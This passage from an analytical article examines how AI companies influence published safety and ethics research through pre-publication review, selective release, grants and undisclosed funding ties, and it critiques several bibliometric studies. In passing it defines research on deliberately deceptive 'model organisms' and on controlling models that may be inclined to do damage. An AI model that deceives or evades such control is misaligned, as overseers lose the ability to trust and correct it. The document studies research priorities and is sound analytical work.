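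Finally, firms may leave the subject to universities and read the results. This would fit the evidence that patents cite over four times as many university papers on responsible AI as company papers, and that companies usually take up a topic after academics have introduced it. But the companies whose patents cite this research most are IBM, Microsoft and Google, which also publish the most of it. Ahmed and colleagues infer that firms need to do some research themselves to use other people's. The companies' size could explain the pattern just as well, because all three file many patents in general.

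### Publication review at Google

The other possibility is that companies stop or change papers their researchers write. Large companies commonly review papers before their staff submit them, if only to protect trade secrets. The best-known dispute over such a review ended Timnit Gebru's job at Google.

Gebru had written *Stochastic Parrots* with colleagues inside and outside Google. It covered the biases, energy use and other drawbacks of large language models, which were becoming important to Google's business. Managers asked the authors to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google treated this as a resignation. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper emphasized harms and left out work already reducing them.

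That could be a fair scientific criticism. Academic reviewers often ask for missing references, but they do not work for a company that sells the technology the paper discusses, and authors can answer them or send the paper to another conference.

The dispute also changed how the paper would appear in a bibliometric study. The version FAccT published lists two authors at the University of Washington and lists Gebru under Black in AI, a non-profit. Margaret Mitchell appears under a joke name with a joke affiliation. A count based on printed affiliations would show no tie to Google, although Google employees helped write the paper and Google reviewed it.

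Later in the month that Gebru left, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) used internal documents and interviews with staff to describe a further layer of review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race or gender. The list also included bias in Google's own services, self-driving vehicles, insurance, religion, China and content recommendation systems. Three employees told the reporters, Dave and Dastin, that the policy had started that June.

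In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about recommendation systems like YouTube's. A draft seen by Reuters raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, but the published version replaced that passage. A senior manager reviewing the paper told its authors to "strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. Google declined to comment. TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* linked the policy to Gebru's departure, although it is unclear whether the process applied to her paper.

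Reuters has strong evidence that the review existed, because it comes from the company's own documents, but much weaker evidence of how often the review mattered. Three cases are few for a company that publishes hundreds of AI papers a year, but the reporters could find only cases that somebody was willing to describe. There would also be no record of projects that researchers never proposed because they expected trouble from the public relations team.

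### Restrictions reported since 2025

More recent reports describe tighter control, partly for commercial reasons. In April 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* that publishing had become harder. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the company had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company had also held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

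If DeepMind does suppress embarrassing findings about both a competitor and itself, it may be trying to avoid a public quarrel or retaliation in kind, as well as to protect its own reputation. Suppressing these findings would make the published record less critical of AI companies in general.

In late 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as the number of jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over it. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the economic research team was in effect becoming the company's advocacy arm, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI responded that the team does rigorous work, including on possible disruption. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research, had earlier found it hard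 to publish on every topic that mattered to him. Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune in 2024 of a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of highly capable AI.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside testers of their models can publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets, which testers with deep access to a model could reveal. A paper by such a tester would list no company affiliation and perhaps no company grant, so most bibliometric studies would count it as independent.

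Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that staff at DeepMind's London office objected in November 2026 to contracts that forbid them to disparage the company. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google answered that it does not apply the clause to former employees and has removed it from new hires' contracts, but researchers want the old contracts changed too. Although the clause covers speech in general, it could still discourage someone from writing a critical paper after leaving, particularly someone who has not heard that Google won't enforce it.

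Most of these accounts come from people who left in disagreement or who spoke anonymously, and the newspapers could not count the papers involved. But in all the accounts, the work at risk is research that makes the company's products or their effects look bad.

### What review does to the published record

Published company papers are therefore a selected sample of what company researchers write, and readers cannot tell from their tone what those researchers found. Suppose a company's staff complete 100 studies of its products, and 40 of them find a serious fault. The company releases 54 of the 60 favourable studies and 6 of the 40 unfavourable ones. Of the 60 published papers, 10% report a serious fault. Another company's staff complete 60 studies, 6 of which find a serious fault, and the company releases them all. The published records are identical, although faults were four times as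 common at the first company. Even when a company releases every study, editing can produce the same result if reviewers have authors describe a serious fault as a challenge for future work.

Selective publication affects how many papers appear as well as their tone, sometimes in the company's favour. Suppose a laboratory writes 980 conventional AI papers and 20 on responsible AI, so 2% of its papers are on responsible AI. If it keeps 300 of the conventional papers secret to protect a commercial lead, the published share rises to 20 out of 700, or nearly 3%. An embargo like DeepMind's could therefore make a company look more interested in responsible AI when its research had not changed.

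Academics also choose not to publish many dull or awkward results, but a university's public relations office doesn't normally approve its professors' research topics. To correct for this difference, researchers would need each company's internal log of the papers its staff submitted for review, including the decisions and requested changes. No company in these reports has published such a log.

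## AI safety papers from companies and universities compared

AI safety is still a small part of AI research, at about 3% of English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. This estimate is based on the broadest count, the newest edition of the *Research Almanac* from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, updated in August 2026. The almanac lists 11,829 safety articles with an author in the United States, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. It also lists 459,932 AI articles with an author in China, or 25% of all AI articles, which implies a total of about 1.84 million. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put safety's share at about 2% for 2018 to 2023.

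ETO ranks companies by output but doesn't give the share of safety articles with a company author. Google has the most articles, at 363, followed by Microsoft (326), IBM (241) and Amazon (194). The top ten companies total 1,787, so at most 3.2% of safety articles have an author from one of the ten, and less if they wrote any together. Other companies add an unknown number. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, so ETO credits each with at most 76 articles.

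These numbers depend heavily on the records of authors' affiliations. Google ranked first among all organisations in the previous edition and is now seventh. The number of US articles fell from about 13,500 to 11,829, even though the new edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, a much bigger year for safety research. A real decline can't explain that drop, which is probably due to the more accurate affiliation data mentioned in ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

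*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers fewer papers but searches their full text for ties to companies. A language model classified 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and found 2,328 on safety. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Google DeepMind appeared on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so between 5% and 10% had a tie to at least one of the three. The post gives no combined figure for all companies. Neither count can therefore show whether companies are more prominent in safety than in the rest of AI research.

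### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid funding research that companies would do anyway. They collected papers by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024, including those that were on the company's website or had a first author who worked there. The papers also had to be about technical ways of developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. This topic requirement excluded most work on bias and privacy, and all work on monitoring products already in use.

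Delaney and colleagues assigned each of the 80 qualifying papers to the best-fitting of eleven categories. The table compares their counts with those for the closest categories in the LessWrong count, which covers all types of author. The two counts cover different years and use different definitions, so small differences between them mean little.

| Company papers, 2022–24 | Number (share) | Closest category at three conferences, 2019–26 | Share |
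|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 (39%) | Alignment training, scalable oversight | 27% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 (24%) | Interpretability | 28% |
| Robustness | 10 (13%) | Adversarial robustness, red-teaming | 25% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2% |
| Power-seeking, honest AI | 6 (8%) | Scheming and deception | 1% |
| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | Agent foundations | 1% |
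| Unlearning | 2 (3%) | None | |
| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | Model organisms | 0.2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Multi-agent safety | 2% |
| Control | 0 | Control | 0.4% |

Researchers working on human feedback train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, and look for ways to do so when the answers are too hard for people to judge. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. "Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave, in order to study this behaviour. Control research aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it is inclined to.

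Delaney and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to three incentives: reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the product. Human feedback serves all three because it makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend customers or break the law. Model organisms serve them poorly because a deliberately deceptive model could make alarming news and strengthen the case for regulation. It could also create legal trouble, since a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if the company knew how its product could fail. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to stay neglected, and control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning to attract somewhat more work.

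The conference figures make this explanation less convincing. Academics have no product to protect, yet papers on model organisms and control are also very rare at conferences where the three companies have ties to at most a tenth of the safety papers. The conference count misses some of this work, which appears only in preprints or blog posts. Even so, since hardly anyone presents these subjects at conferences, their rarity in company research is weak evidence that companies in particular avoid them.

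The count of zero for multi-agent safety, which concerns harm from AI systems interacting with one another, could easily be due to chance. If 2% of safety papers dealt with the subject, a random sample of 80 would include none about one time in five. Delaney and colleagues also say that their search missed relevant work by DeepMind, including a set of cooperation tests called Melting Pot.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a commenter who knew the interpretability literature estimated that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on it. According to the reply, the search missed most of these missing papers because their titles lacked the keywords and the company's website did not link to them. Anthropic wrote about two thirds of the interpretability papers in the study. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's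 history and values more than incentives that all companies share. If the search missed much of DeepMind's work, the data would make interpretability look more like an Anthropic speciality than it was.

### Research before and after deployment

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared papers from five companies with papers from six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind (including the rest of Google), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Delaney and colleagues did not include universities for comparison.

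Strauss and colleagues took papers from OpenAlex, an open index of research, if the title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex had nothing by Anthropic, so they added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. This gave 9,439 papers on generative AI. They searched these for 23 safety words, including "bias", "privacy", "control" and "testing", and dropped the roughly half that didn't match. They then used an OpenAI language model to pick out the papers that dealt with safety or reliability, which left 1,178. They don't report checking the model's classifications against human judgements.

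The model also put each safety paper into one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- post-deployment risks and model traits
- ethics and bias
- multi-agent and agentic safety
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

To avoid counting joint papers twice, Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among its authors. If two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half the paper and half its citations. Companies had 1,527 papers in total, including 255 on safety, and universities had 3,578, including 438 on safety. Under the study's definition, safety therefore made up 17% of the companies' published research and 12% of the universities'. The study reports this comparison only in a footnote, which gives the shares as 16% and 12%.

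The study's main argument is that companies concentrated their safety papers in alignment and in testing and evaluation, which mostly involve examining a model before its release. Companies published little on policy or on the effects of products in use. Universities gave more attention to ethics and bias. The study's summary states that only academics now study ethics and bias, but the main text makes the weaker claim that the subject is "far more prominent" in academic work.

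The categories don't reliably show whether a paper concerns a model before or after release, because testing and work on privacy or bias can happen at either stage. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to sort the testing papers by stage, and the models classified only 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with deployed systems. The proportion was apparently about the same for companies and universities. That supports the complaint that researchers neglect deployment, but it doesn't show that companies neglect it more than universities do.

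Companies look more dominant when measured by citations than by number of papers. The average company paper had 78 citations, and the average university paper had 22. These figures can depend on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to lack OpenAI's best-known paper on training with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all the OpenAI papers in the data.

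The way Strauss and colleagues collected papers may also have affected the topics they found. For Anthropic and OpenAI, they used website posts, including a list that Delaney and colleagues had assembled while looking for work on safe development. For the other companies, they relied on OpenAlex. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, another LessWrong post, warns against comparing DeepMind's index of papers with the posts that OpenAI and Anthropic choose to feature on their websites. Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm those of Delaney and colleagues, but the two studies share some data.

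#### The search for high-risk subjects

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to risky uses and to known failures. The percentages below are shares of each group's whole output.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
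| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Any of these | 67 (4.4%) | 217 (6.1%) |

Companies neglect these risks only modestly compared with universities, and only in a few subjects, although Strauss and colleagues write that companies "severely neglect" them. Companies devoted a smaller share of their papers than universities did to medicine, misinformation and finance, but twice the share to accuracy, even though false answers have already led to lawsuits. The shares were about equal for persuasion and flattery, and no paper from either group dealt with addiction or attachment to chatbots.

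Many of the papers in the table are not about risk. The finance search included any paper with the word "financial" in its abstract, so a paper on predicting share prices would count. The study classified only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers as safety papers, compared with about 40% across all eight subjects. The medical search could also miss relevant work, because its terms included "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance" but not "patient" or "diagnosis".

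### How the definition of safety changes the result

Suppose that 100 company papers and 100 university papers on AI include the following:

| Subject | Company | University |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 12 | 6 |
| Misuse | 3 | 4 |
| Bias | 2 | 12 |
| Everything else | 83 | 78 |
| **Safety, narrow definition** | **12** | **6** |
| **Safety, wide definition** | **17** | **22** |

If safety means only alignment and control, companies publish two thirds of all safety papers, twice as many as universities. If it also includes misuse and bias, the companies' share falls to 44% and universities publish more. A critic and a defender of the companies could therefore each choose the definition that suits them and still report the papers accurately. Under the wider definition, alignment and control make up 71% of the companies' safety papers and 27% of the universities'.

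In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They deliberately used a narrow definition of safety, taken from the frameworks in which AI companies say which dangers would make them act. The definition covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. It treats social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper presents it mainly as a safety problem. They found 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics, so safety papers made up about a third of the combined total.

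Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort papers from many of the same conferences. They found 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on both, so about half were on safety. Their definition of safety includes robustness and explainability, which Silva and Oduro put in a separate class. ETO's definition is also broad, but it covers a different range, including bias, robustness and explainability while leaving out most privacy research and much policy work.

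A narrow definition can also determine a study's findings in advance. Only 8 of Silva and Oduro's safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. They admit that their rules classify most research on racial bias as ethics, so part of this result follows from the definition. They therefore also looked at the words that papers on race used for the harm, regardless of how the papers were classified. Only 3 of 254 described it in terms of safety. This shows that researchers themselves separate safety from ethics in much the same way, though a model still classified which words belonged to safety.

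Companies' own use of the word "safety" complicates the comparison. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* examined 424 of OpenAI's web articles and 180 of its publications. The web articles used "safety" to cover security, governance and transparency. A search for "safety" would find them but miss academic papers that use "accountability" for the same problem. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found a similar split in vocabulary between AI safety and AI ethics research. Words for catastrophic risk appeared only in the safety papers it examined, while effects on jobs and the environment featured much more in the ethics papers.

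A study limited to the large technical conferences would miss much of the research on bias, whether it came from companies or universities. Of the safety papers Silva and Oduro studied, 97% appeared at conferences on machine learning or language technology, but a third of the ethics papers appeared at FAccT, AIES or EAAMO.

### Why companies and universities study different things

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial interest first. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its product gives regulators and potential plaintiffs material to use against it. But companies published proportionally more than universities on hallucinations, which are a legal risk. This is probably because a model that makes fewer mistakes is easier to sell. Commercial interest may therefore lead companies to study faults they can profit from fixing and to avoid measuring harm they would have to pay for.

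This explanation is plausible but too flexible, because it can account for any research companies do as useful to them and any they don't do as embarrassing. Delaney and colleagues at least made predictions that later counts could prove wrong. They expected companies to avoid research on model organisms, but noted an exception in Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered it.

Access to large models explains some of the difference. Safety evaluations made up 11% of the company papers in Delaney and colleagues' study, while evaluations of dangerous capabilities made up 2% of the safety papers at the three conferences. Companies can test a model before anyone else has it, and they increasingly need such tests to satisfy regulators. But interpretability research doesn't require the largest models, and Delaney and colleagues think universities are well placed to do it, yet companies still devoted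 about a quarter of their safety papers to it.

Companies do not lead the field in research on AI products in use, at least in public, although they have records of what users ask, how models answer and what goes wrong. Outsiders see very little of this data. Legal risk, trade secrets, users' privacy and internal review before publication explain the gap better than a lack of means.

Academics also neglect deployment, probably because they can't get the data. Only 0.8% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro studied drew on deployed systems and 1.1% on studies of people, compared with 4.8% and 10.5% of the ethics papers. Silva and Oduro did not record company ties, but the LessWrong figures suggest that the three best-known safety companies wrote only a small part of this literature. Companies and universities may therefore neglect deployment for different reasons, and giving outsiders access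 to the data, as Strauss and colleagues recommend, would help only with the lack of university research.

Staff's own beliefs also influence what companies research. Delaney and colleagues point out that the founders of all three companies wanted to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Someone who joined Anthropic because they feared a catastrophe would probably choose to work on alignment without any commercial pressure. Strauss and colleagues also think this outlook has shaped research, and that it spread to universities, including Berkeley and Stanford. Where academics share the outlook, comparing their research with that of companies will understate its effect.

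Finally, the result depends on which universities and companies a study includes. Stanford, New York University and Washington have medical schools, and no AI company has one. Without the medical papers, the share on high-risk subjects would be about 4.7% for universities and 3.8% for companies. The gap would be half as large and small enough to be chance. (This assumes that none of the medical papers also counted under another subject.)

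The selection of companies is also odd. Strauss and colleagues left out IBM, which ranks third among companies in ETO's count of safety articles and has published a good deal on fairness. Including IBM might well raise the companies' share of research on bias. They also left out Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba, as well as Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which rank second and third among all organisations in ETO's count. The comparison therefore covers a few American companies and elite American universities, and provides little evidence about the rest of the field.

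### Company money for outside safety researchers

Strauss et al. and Delaney et al. measured only employment, not company grants to academics. No published study appears to measure how much safety research outside companies relies on company grants, model credits or fellowships, or to compare this support with philanthropic funding. A company might influence far more researchers through such support than it employs.

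A paper can have both public and company support. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) acknowledges public money from Flanders, the European Union and the United States. It also acknowledges an Apple fellowship for one author and OpenAI credits that paid for its experiments. Researchers who count only company grants might classify this paper as publicly funded, but if they counted any company tie, they would group it with papers by OpenAI's own staff.

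The LessWrong count of conference papers comes closest to the missing study, because it searched acknowledgements for funders. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by a co-founder of Facebook, appeared in 120 of about 2,300 safety papers, or 5%. The Long-Term Future Fund appeared in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. The post has no corresponding figure for company grants. It also counts work from Anthropic's fellowship programme as Anthropic's, so its 51 Anthropic papers may include some by fellows.

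Studies of AI research in general don't fill the gap. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues traced company funding through AI papers but didn't separate out safety papers. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, analysed 104,226 scientific papers that cite large AI models and distinguished credits from grants. But their "private" category groups Google and OpenAI with Open Philanthropy and other foundations, so it can't show whether companies and philanthropies fund different research.

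Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers acknowledging credits from a company were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use a model whose weights anyone can download. The difference halved after they adjusted for model size, and it was no longer significant in the papers with complete data on authors' countries. They treat it only as an association. Still, OpenAI credits work only on OpenAI's platform. They can pay for thousands of test questions to a closed model, but they don't let a researcher see the model's internal workings. In safety research, credits could therefore favour testing over interpretability even if the company attached no conditions to them.

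Grants may favour some topics more openly. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) observes that past grants went mainly to technical safety, citing OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute is a government body, so companies are not the only funders that prefer technical work. A comparison of company grants with philanthropic ones would have to allow for that.

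Such a comparison looks feasible because the code and paper lists behind the LessWrong count are public. Someone could add companies to the count's list of funders and count fellows separately from employees. The comparison would still miss any support that researchers didn't acknowledge.

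## Funding found in acknowledgements and funding left undisclosed

Printed affiliations are easy to collect in bulk, so most large studies count employers and miss grants. Research on natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI concerned with text and speech, shows how much these counts can miss. Most NLP papers are in one free archive, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) Anthology.

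In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) searched the author affiliations of 78,187 papers in this archive, dating from 1965 to 2022, for the 100 largest technology companies on a stock exchange list. The share of papers with an author at one of these companies rose from 1.5% in 1995 to 5% in 2017 and 14% in 2022. It rose more steeply at the two leading conferences, from 5% in 2013–15 to 20% in 2019–21 at ACL, and from 3% to about 25% over the same period at EMNLP.

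These figures are now out of date, and they were probably too low even at the time. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, searched 58,687 papers from much of the same archive for brand names, including OpenAI, and for corporate endings such as "Ltd" and "GmbH". They found a company author on 36% of the papers from 2022, more than twice the earlier figure, and on 28% of all papers since 2000. The two studies covered somewhat different venues, but their different lists of companies must explain much of the gap, because a stock exchange list leaves out OpenAI, Hugging Face and every small start-up.

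Abdalla and colleagues' data also suggest an undercount. They picked one author at random from each 2022 ACL paper and looked that person up online. Of these authors, 30% worked for a company, so at least about 30% of that year's ACL papers had a company author. The automatic search had found only 20% in the three years before.

The researchers looked people up because, they said, few authors report funding or employment in a paper's acknowledgements. Their final sample was 681 people, after nine asked to withdraw and eleven could not be reached. Among professors with enough information online, 66% had received company grants or awards. The figure was 72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe. Among students, 74% had held a company scholarship or internship.

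The CV figures are less reliable than the affiliation counts. A second person checked 20 of the authors, and the two checkers agreed in 85% of cases on whether someone had a company grant, but in only 54% on exactly which companies. When they disagreed, it was usually because one had found something the other had missed. As in the study of four universities, people with no information online could also differ from the rest. Abdalla and colleagues point out that those with the most company ties might be the least willing to post a CV, or the most willing.

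### Funders named in acknowledgements

Acknowledgements are quicker to collect than CVs, and they link funding to a particular paper. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues used them to sort 49,811 papers published at ten AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 into those funded by companies, those funded by public or non-profit bodies, and those that were unfunded. One person classified the frequent funder names by hand, and those names covered 74% of all mentions of funding.

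"Unfunded" here means only that the database recorded no funder. Google's employees do not need a grant to write a paper, so a paper written entirely by Google staff may well name no funder and count as unfunded. An organisation also counted as no funding if the person classifying the names could not tell what it was. Some company money therefore ended up in the unfunded group, which looks the most independent.

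| Measure | Company-funded | Public or non-profit | No recorded funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Mean citations | 304 | 171 | 49 |
| h-index of the group | 570 | 893 | 380 |
| h-index divided by papers | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| Mean age of the works cited, in years | 4.79 | 4.92 | 5.03 or 5.08 |

(The study gives both figures for the last entry.)

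#### Citation impact

The median company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or non-profit funding, and more than eight times as many as the median paper with no recorded funder.

Gnewuch and colleagues put more weight on a different comparison, in which 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% of the other groups. Each percentage is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of *h* if *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each. The threshold for "high impact" was therefore 570 citations for company-funded papers but 893 for publicly funded ones.

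Dividing the h-index by the number of papers also favours small groups. Suppose 10*N*/*c* papers in any group of *N* have at least *c* citations. The h-index is then the square root of 10*N*, which is 32 for a group of 100 papers and 63 for a group of 400. The small group scores 32% and the large one 16%, although their papers are equally well cited. The publicly funded group had about five times as many papers as the company-funded group. On the same assumption, that difference in size alone would reduce 12% to about 5%, close to the 4% that Gnewuch and colleagues found.

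They also report a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, and write that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. The correct figure is under 2%, because the share of variation is the square of the correlation. Company-funded papers have more citations on average, but knowing who funded a paper does little to help predict its citation count.

Another measure, the Citation Preference Ratio, divides the citations a group receives from AI papers by the number it would receive if its share of citations matched its share of papers. A group with 10% of the papers and 15% of the citations would score 1.5. The ratio for company-funded papers rose above 1 in 2021, but papers without a recorded funder scored higher until 2022. This is odd given their low median, and may be because they include some famous papers by company staff.

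#### Insularity and recency

Gnewuch and colleagues measured insularity by taking the share of citations in company-funded papers that went to other company-funded papers, then subtracting the average share that went to company-funded papers across all three groups. If company-funded work received 10% of the citations in company-funded papers and 7% in each of the other two groups, the average would be 8% and the score would be 2 percentage points.

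The actual score was also about 2 points, so company-funded papers do cite one another disproportionately. But publicly funded and unfunded papers scored higher for citing their own kind, so by this measure company-funded papers were the least insular of the three groups, although the study's title attributes "greater insularity" to them. A count of the fields that papers cite gives the title a little more support. The ten most cited fields received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers, compared with 75% in publicly funded papers and 72% in unfunded ones.

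"Recency bias" refers to the age of the works a paper cites. A 2022 paper that cites one work from 2010 and another from 2020 has a mean citation age of seven years. On average, company-funded papers cited work that was 0.13 years (about seven weeks) newer than the work publicly funded papers cited, and about three months newer than the work unfunded papers cited. NLP and computer vision made up 58% of the company-funded papers. If researchers in those fields cite newer work than other AI researchers do, the mix of subjects could explain the whole difference.

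#### Why more citations do not show bias

None of these measures compares what papers conclude. Authors cite a work because they rely on it, because others cite it, or because they think it is wrong. Gnewuch and colleagues mention PyTorch, a free software library from Meta. Researchers who use the library cite the paper that introduced it, whatever they think of Meta.

Companies may also give grants to researchers who are already widely cited, just as they may recruit them. This would produce a citation advantage even if the funding did not influence what the researchers wrote. A company could also pay for dozens of flattering evaluations of its products that nobody cites, which would bias the conclusions without producing a citation advantage.

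If company money distorts some papers, the highly cited ones will spread the bias further and do more damage. That is a good reason to check highly cited company-funded papers first, but a paper's citation count does not show whether it is biased.

### Ties that authors leave out

Acknowledgements include only what authors choose to disclose. Measuring what they omit requires finding authors' industry ties independently and comparing them with the published paper. No study of AI ethics or safety papers appears to have done this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did it for 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Their percentages may not apply to AI ethics, but they measure failures of disclosure directly.

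They looked up all 1,210 authors in OpenAlex and searched for earlier papers showing that an author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, acknowledged money from one of them, or written with one of their employees. They added the awards that Meta and Google had announced, and checked every job and grant by hand against other sources.

Within the journals' disclosure periods, 49% of the articles had a tie, but only 20% revealed one anywhere in the text, and only 13% explicitly declared competing interests. Another 227 articles declared no competing interests, but 42% of those had a tie.

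Much of this is probably not deliberate concealment. The most common tie was having written a paper with a company employee, which many academics would not consider a competing interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that authors should also disclose funding from a competitor of the company they study, such as a Google grant when the article is about Facebook, but some authors may not have considered this. The different kinds of tie were about as common in papers that disclosed them as in papers that did not, so authors were also leaving out grants, not only co-authorships.

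Authors with longer ties to companies disclosed them only slightly more often. Those with one year of ties did so on about 52% of their papers and those with ten years on about 58%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Disclosure had not clearly improved over time either.

Only 21% of authors had a tie, although half the articles did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author had received money from a company or collaborated with it, counting each company separately. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total, and one author had 33 such years. The same few people may therefore have written many of the company-linked papers. If so, researchers who compare the content of papers would learn less about company money than they would from the same number of papers by separate teams.

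Some editors and reviewers also had company ties, which the published articles did not mention. Of 80 academics who had edited articles in the sample, 34% had a tie, and they handled 35% of the articles with an academic editor. About 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals published had one. An article by authors with no company ties could therefore still have been handled by an editor who had them.

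#### Differences in topic

Company ties were more common than average in research on sharing misinformation and less common than average in research on platform dynamics. In the other three groups of articles, on mental health, political behaviour and social networks, the share with ties was close to the overall 49%. The abstracts on misinformation often described experiments in which people see false headlines and decide whether to share them. Such work draws attention to users' choices, while work on platform dynamics is more likely to reveal problems with the product.

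Companies may therefore have steered research away from their products. But each group contained only 31 to 82 articles, and scientists who already preferred to study users may have been more likely to work with companies.

Company-linked articles had about twice the impact of the others overall, but articles in the misinformation group, which had the most company ties, averaged only half as many citations as those on platform dynamics. Anyone using citations to look for company influence would have found little sign of it in the misinformation group.

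Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose their own industry ties in detail. They list a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018 that named Jevin West as senior staff but paid West nothing, conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for, and Microsoft's support for a centre to which two of the four authors belong.

### What missing ties do to a comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether company-funded papers criticise companies less often than independent papers do. If some funded papers do not mention their funding, the researcher will file them as independent. Let *m* be the share of papers in the "independent" group that in fact have company money. If authors omit their funding for reasons that have nothing to do with what they wrote, then

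reported gap = (1 − *m*) × true gap.

In the social media sample, 80 of every 100 articles disclosed no tie, but 29 of those 80 had one, so *m* is about 36%. A researcher who relied on the articles' own text would report a true gap of 20 percentage points as about 13 points.

The effect is smaller where company funding is rare. About 10% of the AI conference papers that Gnewuch and colleagues studied acknowledged company money. If the true share were 20%, 10 of every 90 papers that don't acknowledge company money would be in the wrong group, and a gap between the groups would shrink by only a ninth. If the true share were 50%, 40 of the 90 would be in the wrong group, and the gap would shrink by almost half. The true share is unknown, so nobody knows how much to correct a comparison based on these acknowledgements.

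The same formula applies when a study compares papers by employer and ignores grants. Hagendorff and Meding found that company papers used ethical keywords 3.1 points less often than academic papers, but 15% to 20% of the academic papers thanked a company. Even if all of those papers had company grants, and a grant had the same effect as a company job, removing them would widen the gap to at most 3.9 points. Acknowledged grants therefore could not have hidden a large difference in that study, though unacknowledged grants might have.

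#### When disclosure depends on the content

The formula fails if authors' decisions to disclose are related to what they wrote. In an invented sample, 100 papers have company money and 100 do not. Twenty of the funded papers criticise a company, compared with 40 of the independent ones, so the true gap is 20 percentage points. In each of the last three rows of the table, half of the funded papers disclose their funding.

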